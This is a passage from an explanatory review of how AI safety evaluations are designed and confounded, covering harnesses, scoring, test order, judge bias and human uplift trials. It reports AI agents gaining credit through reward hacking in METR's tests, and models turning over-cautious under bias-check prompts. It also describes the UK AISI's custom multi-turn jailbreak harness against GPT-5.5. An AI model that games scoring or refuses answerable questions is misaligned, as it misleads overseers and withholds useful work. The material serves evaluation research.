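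Gringras had to change the scoring along with the format, so the 19.6-point gap cannot be attributed to format alone. For multiple-choice questions, a program extracted the letter the model had chosen and compared it with the correct one. For open-ended questions, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answer against a rubric. The model might flatter users less when it can write a paragraph than when it has to pick A or B. Or it might express the same opinion in both formats, and the judge might score it more leniently than the answer key does. The gap could come from either effect or both.

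Separating the two would require scoring the same kind of answer with both methods. For example, people who don't know which model wrote an open-ended answer could match it to one of the original options, and the program could then score that option with the answer key. Gringras had a language model audit 30 open-ended BBQ answers, and it found no lenient verdicts, but he considers blind rescoring by people a stronger check.

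In his post, Gringras argued that a lenient judge would have raised the scores on all five tests, but the scores on two fell. The October version concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, because the judge used a different rubric for each benchmark and may have been lenient on some and strict on others. The two comparison tests are also weak evidence on their own. The set about AI had ten questions, so with five models and two ways of running them, the scores are 77 and 76 correct answers out of 100.

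A model's MMLU score should fall without the answer options, because the model can no longer guess among them. A model that knew 76.2% of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest would score about 82% on the multiple-choice version. Guessing alone could explain around six of the nine points. A somewhat lenient judge could have made the fall smaller.

The gap can still mislead someone comparing published results. If one developer reports a multiple-choice score and another an open-ended one, the protocol alone could produce a five-point difference on BBQ.

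### Corrections since March

Several of the study's figures changed between the March and October versions.

| Figure | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Answers analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Change under map-reduce, in points | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| Format gap on BBQ, in points | +16.2 | +4.8 |
| Non-sycophantic answers with direct access | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Variation due to benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
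| Variation due to harness | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Reliability of a composite score (95% interval) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |

Most of the excluded answers had come from the wrong model. Gringras found that 2,000 sycophancy answers he had attributed to Gemini 3 Pro came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March, those answers had made Gemini 3 Pro look like the most sycophantic of the six models, because it appeared to resist the user's opinion only 6.0% of the time. The gap on BBQ shrank because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%.

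Gringras also withdrew his March conclusion that his finding about harnesses was really a finding about question format. He had based it on an experiment in which he reported that map-reduce made no difference if the format stayed the same. But the harness in that experiment passed the full question, including any options, to every step, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a harness drops the options. In the October version, he still treats the missing options as part of the explanation but doesn't say how large a part.

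The results have other limits. ReAct's small average effect may not apply to agents that browse the web or run code, because its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the answers with detailed records. Gringras built much of the test software with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. Excluding Opus's results, the average loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points, and the other two harnesses no longer have a statistically significant effect. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, not dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception.

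Each harness also had its own prompts, so Gringras can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the harness's structure. In the multi-agent harness, the critic had instructions to look for bias, and accuracy on BBQ questions whose passages contained the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a further test, strongly worded instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Models often became too cautious and replied that the answer couldn't be determined, even when the passage made it clear.

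### Reversing which model looks safer

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether an evaluator can reverse the ranking of two models without changing the models or the questions. They used three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) and five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, BBQ and XSTest. They tried four prompt wordings, three levels of randomness, and prompts with zero, three or five worked examples. They also scored the models in two ways. In the first, the model writes an answer and a program extracts a label from it. In the second, the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

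The first method gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of settings. The second doesn't involve random sampling, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48. One benchmark allows only the second method, so it has 12 combinations.

For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the combinations in which each model scored higher, then divided the smaller count by the total number of combinations. For example, if model A scores higher in 30 of the 48 combinations, model B in 15, and they tie in three, the result is 15/48, or about 31%. A result of zero means that one model never scores higher than the other, and the highest possible result is 50%.

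On every benchmark, at least one pair of models swapped ranks. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared among the 48 combinations. Five still appeared after Li and colleagues removed two choices that are less standard on these benchmarks, the highest level of randomness and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Two models with nearly equal scores swap ranks easily, and a difference of one question is enough to count as a reversal. Each benchmark had just under 300 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of nearly six points. Some of the reversals may therefore involve models that don't really differ in safety. Li and colleagues say their measure shows that reversals exist, not how large they are, and they don't claim that their 48 combinations represent common practice. The models were also much smaller than those in most system cards, and ran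 at reduced numerical precision to fit on consumer hardware.

The result matters most for published comparisons that use a single combination of settings. An evaluator who preferred one model could choose a defensible combination that favours it, and even an honest evaluator who tried only one combination wouldn't know whether the ranking depended on that choice.

Naming the benchmark and the main settings may not be enough to make a test repeatable. In a smaller experiment, Li's team ran Qwen through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages calculated different quantities under the same benchmark name. For instance, one compared the probabilities of complete answers, and another compared those of the letters A to D.

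### Budgets for long tasks

When an AI agent works on a task for hours, its score depends on how much work the testers allow. They usually set this budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

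If a model scored 20% with the smaller budget and gained the full 59%, it would score about 32% with the larger one. Another model that scored 26% with 100 million tokens would look better than the first model's smaller-budget score but worse than its larger-budget score. Because 59% is the largest gain, not a typical one, nobody can use it to convert scores from one budget to the other.

OpenAI recommends that testers describe a score that is still rising as performance under a particular harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. A model's failure with a budget of 10 million tokens is little evidence that it would also fail for an attacker who can pay for 100 million.

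The same token limit can constrain one model more than another. Gringras had planned to let models write up to 2,048 tokens per call in the harnesses and 1,024 with direct access, but a configuration error set the limit at 1,024 throughout. On the refusal benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro's final reply ran to at least 1,000 tokens in 42% of the logged cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2, so the limit probably cut off many of Gemini's replies and few of GPT-5.2's.

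Token prices also differ between models. When attackers can try repeatedly, OpenAI suggests that testers consider the expected cost of one success. Suppose one model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time at $40 per attempt, and another succeeds 50% of the time at $1,000 per attempt. If the attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 20 attempts with the first model ($800 in total) and two with the second ($2,000). The first model is therefore cheaper to misuse, despite its much lower success rate, provided the attacker can recognise when an attempt has worked.

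### How to score a cheat

The research organisation METR measures AI agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task that METR predicts an agent will complete with a given reliability, such as 50%, measured by how long the task would typically take a person. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes involved reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the intended work. When METR changed the scoring rule to stop counting those successes, its estimate from the same attempts fell to about six hours.

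When an agent succeeds by cheating, testers can score the attempt in at least three ways. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 50 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. The success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the testers exclude the 20 cheating attempts.

Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gives the share of tasks that the agent completed as intended. This may understate ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. Excluding these attempts may overstate ability, because an agent might cheat mainly on the tasks it can't do. Counting them as successes measures only how often the agent passed the scoring program's checks.

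A small change in the success rate can cause a large change in the time horizon. For example, an agent's success rate might fall by ten percentage points each time the task length doubles, reaching 50% at 12 hours. If reviewers then reclassify enough successes as cheating to lower the rate by another ten points at every length, the agent reaches 50% at six hours instead.

Reward hacking confounds a comparison when testers treat it differently for different models. If they review the newest model's successes by hand but keep an older model's unreviewed score, the older model will look better than it should. Applying the same lenient rule to both would still favour whichever model cheats more, but the scores would measure the same quantity.

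Ordinary answers need scoring rules too. In Gringras's study, Llama 4 often discussed several options before settling on one, so he had the scoring program read the last answer in each reply instead of the first. This raised Llama's accuracy in one BBQ test from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models. Results also depended on how he treated replies in which the program found no answer. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the ReAct harness lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points if he counted these replies as unsafe, and raised it by 0.6 points if he left them out.

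Some differences came from mistakes. While testing ready-made agent frameworks, Gringras found that a scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of a chosen option, so it marked replies that began "I can determine that" as wrong. The gap between a framework that encouraged long replies and one that encouraged single letters was 48 points before he corrected the error and 15 points after. He found the error by reading the replies alongside their scores; his statistical checks had not detected it.

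### Shared and tailored harnesses

OpenAI recommends choosing the harness according to the claim. To compare models, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness for all the models or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. This makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as an example. When METR expanded its set of tasks and switched to different testing software, it retested models on the new setup.

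To estimate the most a system can do, testers need the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. A shared harness may lack something the system needs, and the results would then understate its ability. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when its harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as the record of a long task grows.

Tests of safeguards should likewise match the resources of the expected attacker. When the UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5, it used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a custom harness. The harness carried a jailbreak across conversation turns and applied it to all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about simple attacks.

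These aims conflict when models need different tools. Suppose two models complete the following shares of a set of hacking tasks in two harnesses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Harness 2 | 45% | 65% |

With conditions identical for both models, a tester who uses only the first harness will find A 20 points ahead, and one who uses only the second will find B 20 points ahead. If each model gets the harness that suits it better, B leads 65% to 60%. That is a fair comparison of two complete systems, but it doesn't show that model B is better in general. Testing both models on both harnesses shows that the ranking depends on the harness, but requires twice as many tests.

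Tailored harnesses also make unequal effort more likely, because a developer can spend months on tools for its own model, while an outside tester may have only a few days for each system. OpenAI says that a custom harness for each task and system would be ideal for getting the best performance but is currently impractical. It suggests the open-source version of Codex as one possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. Competitors might reasonably object that a harness built by OpenAI may suit OpenAI's models better than theirs.

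An unsuitable harness is a particular problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, because it makes a model look safer than it is. If a developer tests an old and a new model in the harness it designed for the old one, similar scores don't show that the new model is no more dangerous. The developer can also test the new model in a harness tailored to it and, if that score is much higher, should use it to decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

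## Test order, learning and timing

Two tests can use the same questions, harness, budget and scoring rules but take place at different times. People who attack one safeguard in the morning may be more skilled when they attack another in the afternoon. An order effect is a difference in results caused by a test's place in a sequence. Medical researchers have long had to deal with order effects because they often give the same patients two treatments in turn.

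In the simplest version of this design, a crossover trial, each participant receives treatments A and B in a random order. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, describe two hazards. Carryover is an effect of the earlier treatment that persists into the next period. A period effect comes from the passage of time, for example because the patients' illness changes during the trial. Giving the two orders to different groups is a form of counterbalancing that cancels simple order effects.

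### Two protocols, two sessions

Suppose that red-teaming protocols A and B are equally good at exposing a chatbot's failures. A team finds 30 failures with the protocol it uses first and 40 with the one it uses second, because by then the testers know the chatbot better. If the team runs A and then B, B looks a third better. A second, equally skilled team runs B and then A, and finds 30 failures with B and 40 with A. Each protocol averages 35 failures across the two teams, so the false difference disappears.

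Now suppose testers learn more from A than from B. Experience with A adds 15 failures to a later session with B, while experience with B adds only 5 to a later session with A.

| | A, equal learning | B, equal learning | A, unequal learning | B, unequal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs A, then B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Team that runs B, then A | 40 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Average over both teams | 35 | 35 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
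| First sessions only | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When learning is unequal, a counterbalanced comparison makes B look five failures better than A, even though the protocols are equal. If experience with A adds *a* failures to B's later session, and experience with B adds *b* to A's, then B's average rises by *a*/2 and A's by *b*/2. The comparison is therefore wrong by (*a* − *b*)/2, however many teams take part. Only the first sessions are free of this error, because no earlier testing affects them.

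Adding more test orders doesn't always solve the problem. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines a design as balanced for carryover if each treatment comes immediately before every other treatment equally often. With three protocols, testers can do this by using all six possible orders. But the two-team design above already meets this definition and still produced the false difference.

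### When to use separate groups

In the example, the team that began with A found 75 failures in all, and the other team found 65. If the teams are equally skilled, that gap of ten is *a* − *b*. Li, Yu and colleagues warn that checking the totals for unequal carryover, and using only the first sessions if there is any, gives biased estimates. One reason is that skilled testers do well in both sessions. If the better testers happen to start with A, their total will be higher, which looks like unequal carryover. The researchers will then use only the first sessions, where the testers' greater skill also favours A.

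Researchers therefore have to choose the design before they see the results. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends considering a crossover only if the patients' condition is stable, the treatment works fairly quickly and its effect disappears soon after it stops. Doctors often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, to let the first one wear off. Li, Yu and colleagues say a crossover is inappropriate for vaccines, for example, because a vaccine can change a patient permanently. Learning a jailbreak is more like getting a vaccine than taking a painkiller, because a tester won't forget it during a week's break.

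If one protocol may teach testers something useful for the other, separate groups are the better design, because each tester uses only one protocol and has nothing to carry over. In a crossover, each tester's skill affects both scores and cancels out when researchers compare the two. Skill differences don't cancel out this way between separate groups, so researchers need at least twice as many testers for the same precision. If lasting differences in skill account for three quarters of the variation in scores, they need eight times as many, or 80 people instead of 10. A crossover may still be reasonable if the protocols are very different, or if both teach about the same amount.

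An AI model is easier to test repeatedly than a person because testers can usually start a new conversation with no record of earlier ones, if any memory feature is off. But order can matter a great deal within a single prompt or conversation.

### Answer options and other material in a prompt

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that accept both text and images. They presented each item in six orders, shuffling one of five things: the answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, images, or a mixture of text and images. An item counted as a "flip" if the model's answer changed at least once. For answer options, they compared the content of the chosen option, not its letter, because shuffling can change an option's letter.

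On average, shuffling the options changed the answer on 36% of questions. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 79% for the smallest model. Gemini-Pro 3.1 was the most stable model across all five kinds of shuffling, but it still changed its answer on 13.4% of questions.

Some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this for two Gemini models by sending prompts six times in the same order. On one general knowledge test, order accounted for roughly half to three quarters of the flips. On a set of medical images, Gemini-Pro's flip rate was 10% with shuffling and 3% without. They ran this control only on Gemini, so the other models' flip rates reflect both order and ordinary randomness. The rates also depend on the number of orders tested, since a seventh order could raise them but not lower them.

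A high flip rate doesn't necessarily distort a model's average score, because changes from wrong to right can offset changes from right to wrong. But across 26 sets of Gemini results, average accuracy was 58.0% with the least favourable orders and 67.4% with the most favourable, a gap large enough to matter in many comparisons between models. Testers can use several random orders and give both models the same set. A single shared order isn't enough, because it may suit one model better.

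Some questions depend on the order of the material. The researchers excluded 52 of the 70 items in one image test because those items referred to positions, as in a question about "the second picture". The position of the question can also affect scores. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found that models scored over 14 points higher when background text came before a multiple-choice question and its options than when it came after them.

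These tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, but the problem also arises with moral questions. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) argues that the models appear to lean towards one answer because of how the choices are presented, not because their moral judgement changes.

### Which answer the judge sees first

In many comparisons, a judge model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Suppose a new chatbot and an old one are equally safe, but the judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20 of 100 requests and divides the other 80 evenly. The new chatbot wins 60 to 40 if its answer always comes first, but the score is 50 to 50 if each chatbot comes first on half of those 20 requests.

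Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers to 439 questions and counted how many of the judges' verdicts changed. For five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the original prompt did. For two judges from 2024, it changed 37 and 21 more.

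Some judges still show this bias, however. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order changed 32.0% of verdicts for a small judge and between 11.7% and 14.7% for stronger ones. These are raw percentages, so they may include verdicts that would have changed on a repeat in the same order. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All eight were biased by position, and the worst changed 24 more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

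Part of such a bias can come from the way researchers read the verdict. One quick method looks only at the first token the judge would produce. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs of answers on which the judge would not naturally have started with its verdict. Swapping the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts when the researchers forced a reading from the first token, but 47.5% when they let the judge write its reply. The judges' accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions, so checking only accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

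Lukassen and colleagues had to correct the answer order in the data they borrowed. The original benchmark always showed the better answer first, so a judge biased toward the first position would have looked accurate. Researchers can remove this bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgments. Averaging works here because the judge model can assess the second order without any memory of the first, whereas a human judge might remember the first verdict.

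### Earlier turns in a conversation

Within a conversation, a model's answer can depend on everything before it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) measured one form of this carryover by giving models earlier reasoning whose conclusion conflicted with the current evidence. The models continued directly from that reasoning in one condition and answered in a separate call in the other.

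On questions that require combining facts from several passages, when old reasoning conflicted with the current evidence, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 24.0% of cases when it continued and 78.0% when it answered in a separate call. Qwen3-14B did so in 14.1% and 60.1% of cases. When the old reasoning and the evidence agreed, a separate call lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points for the two main models.

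The experiment concerns factual questions, but a safety test could have the same weakness. If testers send 200 harmful requests in one long conversation, the model may become more likely to repeat an early refusal or lapse. The failure rate isn't comparable with one from 200 separate conversations. Separate conversations would be the wrong choice for testing attacks that build up over several turns, because testers want to study the influence of earlier turns. In that case, both models need the same sequence of turns or an attacker following the same rules.

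### Requests processed together

Companies often process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Occasionally this changes a word in the model's answer, and with it the rest of the answer. Two tests of the same model could therefore differ because one ran on a busier server.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), accepted for a 2026 ICML workshop, measured how often batching changes the result of a safety test. In its first experiment, on three small models, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts and 0.14% of those on capability prompts. This seemed to show that batching affects refusals in particular.

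Two corrections weakened that result. Kadadekar read 63 answers whose labels had changed and found that only 17 reflected a real change in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a refusal in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. A larger experiment with 15 models then found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels. The ratio between the two rates was 0.94. In that experiment, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%.

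Batching appears to have caused the changes. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the unstable cases, 22 labels changed with ordinary software and none changed with software that keeps the calculations the same for every batch size. A separate experiment tested whether the other requests in the batch affected the results. It found no overall effect, but could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

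An effect of 0.16% is far too small to explain a gap of ten points between two models. It could matter if one model failed twice in 1,000 requests and the other never did. The corrected figure depends on one reviewer's reading, and the experiments don't cover the largest commercial models. A developer can avoid the question by testing both models under the batch conditions it uses for customers.

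### Human testers' second sessions

People carry experience from one session to the next, and they can get tired. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reports an experiment in which drone operators completed simulated missions with and without a decision aid based on eye tracking. Some had the aid in the first session and others in the second. Overall, they performed better with the aid, but the improvement appeared only among those who had worked without it first (*p* < 0.001). Those who started with the aid did about equally well in both sessions (*p* = 0.770).

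Practice could explain this pattern. If everyone improves in the second session, practice adds to the benefit of the aid in one order and hides it in the other. A researcher who tested only one order would have concluded either that the aid was very effective or that it did nothing. Unequal carryover would also make one group do better than the other across both sessions, as in the totals of 75 and 65 above. The experiment found no significant difference of this kind (*p* = 0.543), although a small study could easily miss one.

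*ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising several AI coding agents, compared 16 people's ratings from their first and second sessions on five measures and found no significant differences. With 16 people, this test reliably detects only shifts of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed smaller ones. The researchers acknowledge that learning or carryover may still have occurred.

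Counterbalancing isn't always practical. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) describes two cybersecurity experiments in which people worked both alone and with a language model. For recognising phishing emails, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two orders. For detecting network intrusions, a harder task, they used the same order for everyone to avoid tiring the participants. That may have kept people engaged, but it means the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of practice. Having one group work alone and another work with the model would have avoided both problems, but would have required more people.

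These experiments all concern tools for doing a job, not methods of finding safety failures. Test order is a known hazard whenever the same people use two red-teaming protocols, but apparently no published study has measured its effect in a comparison of whole safety protocols. Nobody knows whether the 15 and 5 in the invented example are realistic.

Researchers could test for order effects by adapting the design of *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), in which 354 people checked a model's work on images in two sessions. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. In the second, every group saw the same images, and the model was right 60% of the time. If the groups' behavior in the second session differs by more than chance would explain, the first session must be the cause. A red-teaming version would give each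 group a different protocol first and then give every group the same one.

### Model versions tested months apart

When a developer compares a new model with last year's, the raters, the attacks and the software may all have changed. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) kept the attacks the same by sending 726 harmful prompts to four models and later to four successors. People rated how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had written it.

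| Developer | Earlier model | Attack success rate | Later model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that safety can get worse from one version to the next. But 17 people rated the earlier answers and 12 rated the later ones. If the second group was stricter, the later models would look more dangerous than they were. A uniform change in strictness can't explain all the results, because two rates rose and two fell, but it could have exaggerated the rises and hidden part of the falls, or the reverse. Strictness may also matter more for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused outright less often than their predecessors, because raters have more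 room to disagree about a partly helpful answer than about a flat refusal.

After allowing for differences between individual raters, the researchers' statistical model still estimates that GPT-5's answers to prompts with images are more harmful than GPT-4o's. The standard errors are about 0.23 to 0.24 when GPT-4o is compared with the later models, but 0.06 to 0.07 when it is compared with the other early models. A gap like this would be expected if largely different people rated the early and later models, because differences in the raters' standards would then add to the uncertainty. The calculation also didn't fully converge, so the estimates are less reliable than one might expect from 82,256 ratings.

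A team can check whether a change of raters affected the results by mixing some of the old model's answers, unlabelled, into the new batch. Suppose the first raters marked 10% of the old model's answers as harmful, and the second raters marked 15% of the new model's. If the second raters also mark 14% of the old answers as harmful, most of the five-point rise comes from the change of raters, and the comparison between models is 14% against 15%.

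Rating old answers again doesn't account for changes in how testers obtain answers, such as a new harness or new attacks. To account for those changes, the team has to run the old model again alongside the new one, which may be impossible once the developer has withdrawn the old model. Paruchuri and colleagues note that providers can update a model without changing its version identifier, so even a model that is still available may have changed. They tested all 18 models within three weeks and published the dates.

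Keeping the attacks fixed also has a disadvantage, because developers may have trained the newer model to resist attacks that were already public, while real attackers have moved on to others. But if testers update the attacks along with the model, two things change at once, as in the example of the new chatbot and its filter. To separate their effects, testers would need to run both sets of attacks on both models.

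## Control groups and human baselines in capability trials

Uplift trials measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a dangerous or difficult task. They compare participants who have access to the system with a control group that works without it. The results still depend on the harness, budget and scoring rules, but also on the participants, who differ in skill and motivation and usually know which group they are in.

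### What a model's score leaves out

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology questions. A novice with access to that model won't necessarily perform like an expert, because the novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill for laboratory work. But a score can also understate a model's usefulness, because a person can question several models for hours and compare their answers, while most biology benchmarks accept a single reply.

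An uplift trial produces two success rates, which researchers can compare as a ratio or as a difference. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, people are three times as likely to succeed, but only two more in every 100 do. If it raises the rate from 30% to 50%, the ratio is only 1.7, but 20 more in every 100 succeed. CSET points out that a trial can also measure whether AI lets people finish faster or produce something more dangerous.

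"Uplift" has other meanings too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

### What the control group may use

In trials about biological risk, the control group usually has internet access. Anthropic argues that testers should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, and for most people that is a web search. But search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so a control group can get AI help without looking for it. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a version of Google's results page without the summaries.

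*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that people in the control group may break the rules by using commercial AI tools after hours. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If a quarter of the control group uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 15. This error is dangerous in a safety trial because it makes the AI look less helpful than it is.

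A developer could instead give the control group its previous model, to measure what the new one adds. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by a factor of 1.3, no single trial will look alarming, but together the five models raise it by a factor of 3.7. Anthropic avoids this problem in its 2026 biological evaluations by measuring uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Many danger thresholds don't specify whether the people in the baseline may use AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

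### Skill, pay and expectations

Random assignment balances the participants' skills only on average. If four of 20 recruits are exceptionally skilled and the researchers divide the 20 at random into two groups of ten, there is a 58% chance that at least three of the four end up in the same group. Larger groups reduce such imbalances, but they don't make the recruits more representative. A trial with undergraduates provides little evidence of how much AI would help trained biologists.

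A bonus for good results makes people try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Most of the people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues received an hourly wage with no performance bonus, and the researchers argue that these participants had little incentive to break the rules. Without a bonus, they also had less reason to persist with a hard problem.

In a drug trial, patients in the control group can take a placebo without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues note that AI access has no placebo. Participants who know they have AI may work more confidently, and those who know they don't may give up sooner. Researchers can at least hide the group assignments from the people who judge the results.

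### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work of this kind. It ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on work with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They received safety training but no technical guidance, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

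The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools on the network and on the devices they supplied. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

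Staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them, and neither the assessors nor the statisticians knew who was in which group. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, which makes it less likely that the control group simply became discouraged. Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had helped.

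Hong and colleagues had registered their primary outcome in advance: the share of participants who completed all three of the core tasks.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| The core task that most people completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

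The difference in the primary outcome was not significant (*p* = 0.759), nor was the difference on any individual task among all participants. The task in the table's second row came closest (*p* = 0.059), and its result became significant (*p* = 0.025) when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions. But participants already knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending. If AI kept some struggling participants interested, or drove others away, the regular attenders in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

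Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The AI also changed during the trial, because participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in August. The trial therefore compared the internet with whatever those three companies offered that summer.

### What nine completions can exclude

The 95% confidence interval for the primary ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

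Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, or about 45 people in total, but only nine did. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the 22-point improvement they had designed the trial to detect. It doesn't exclude a doubling of the completion rate, because the rate was so low that doubling it would be a small change in percentage points.

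The researchers calculated that, with so few successes in the control group, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI (a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%). They would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit happens to match the one in the primary analysis, which measured completion of all three core tasks rather than success at one typical task.

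This post-hoc estimate uses more of the data than the primary analysis, but it deserves less weight as a test of whether AI helps, because the researchers committed to the primary outcome before they could know which outcome would favour AI. An analysis chosen afterwards may owe its result partly to that choice. If AI has no effect and researchers try ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Hong and colleagues reduce this concern by labelling the estimate as post-hoc and by showing that three alternative models give broadly similar pooled results. The estimate is reasonable for planning the next trial, but even at face value its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

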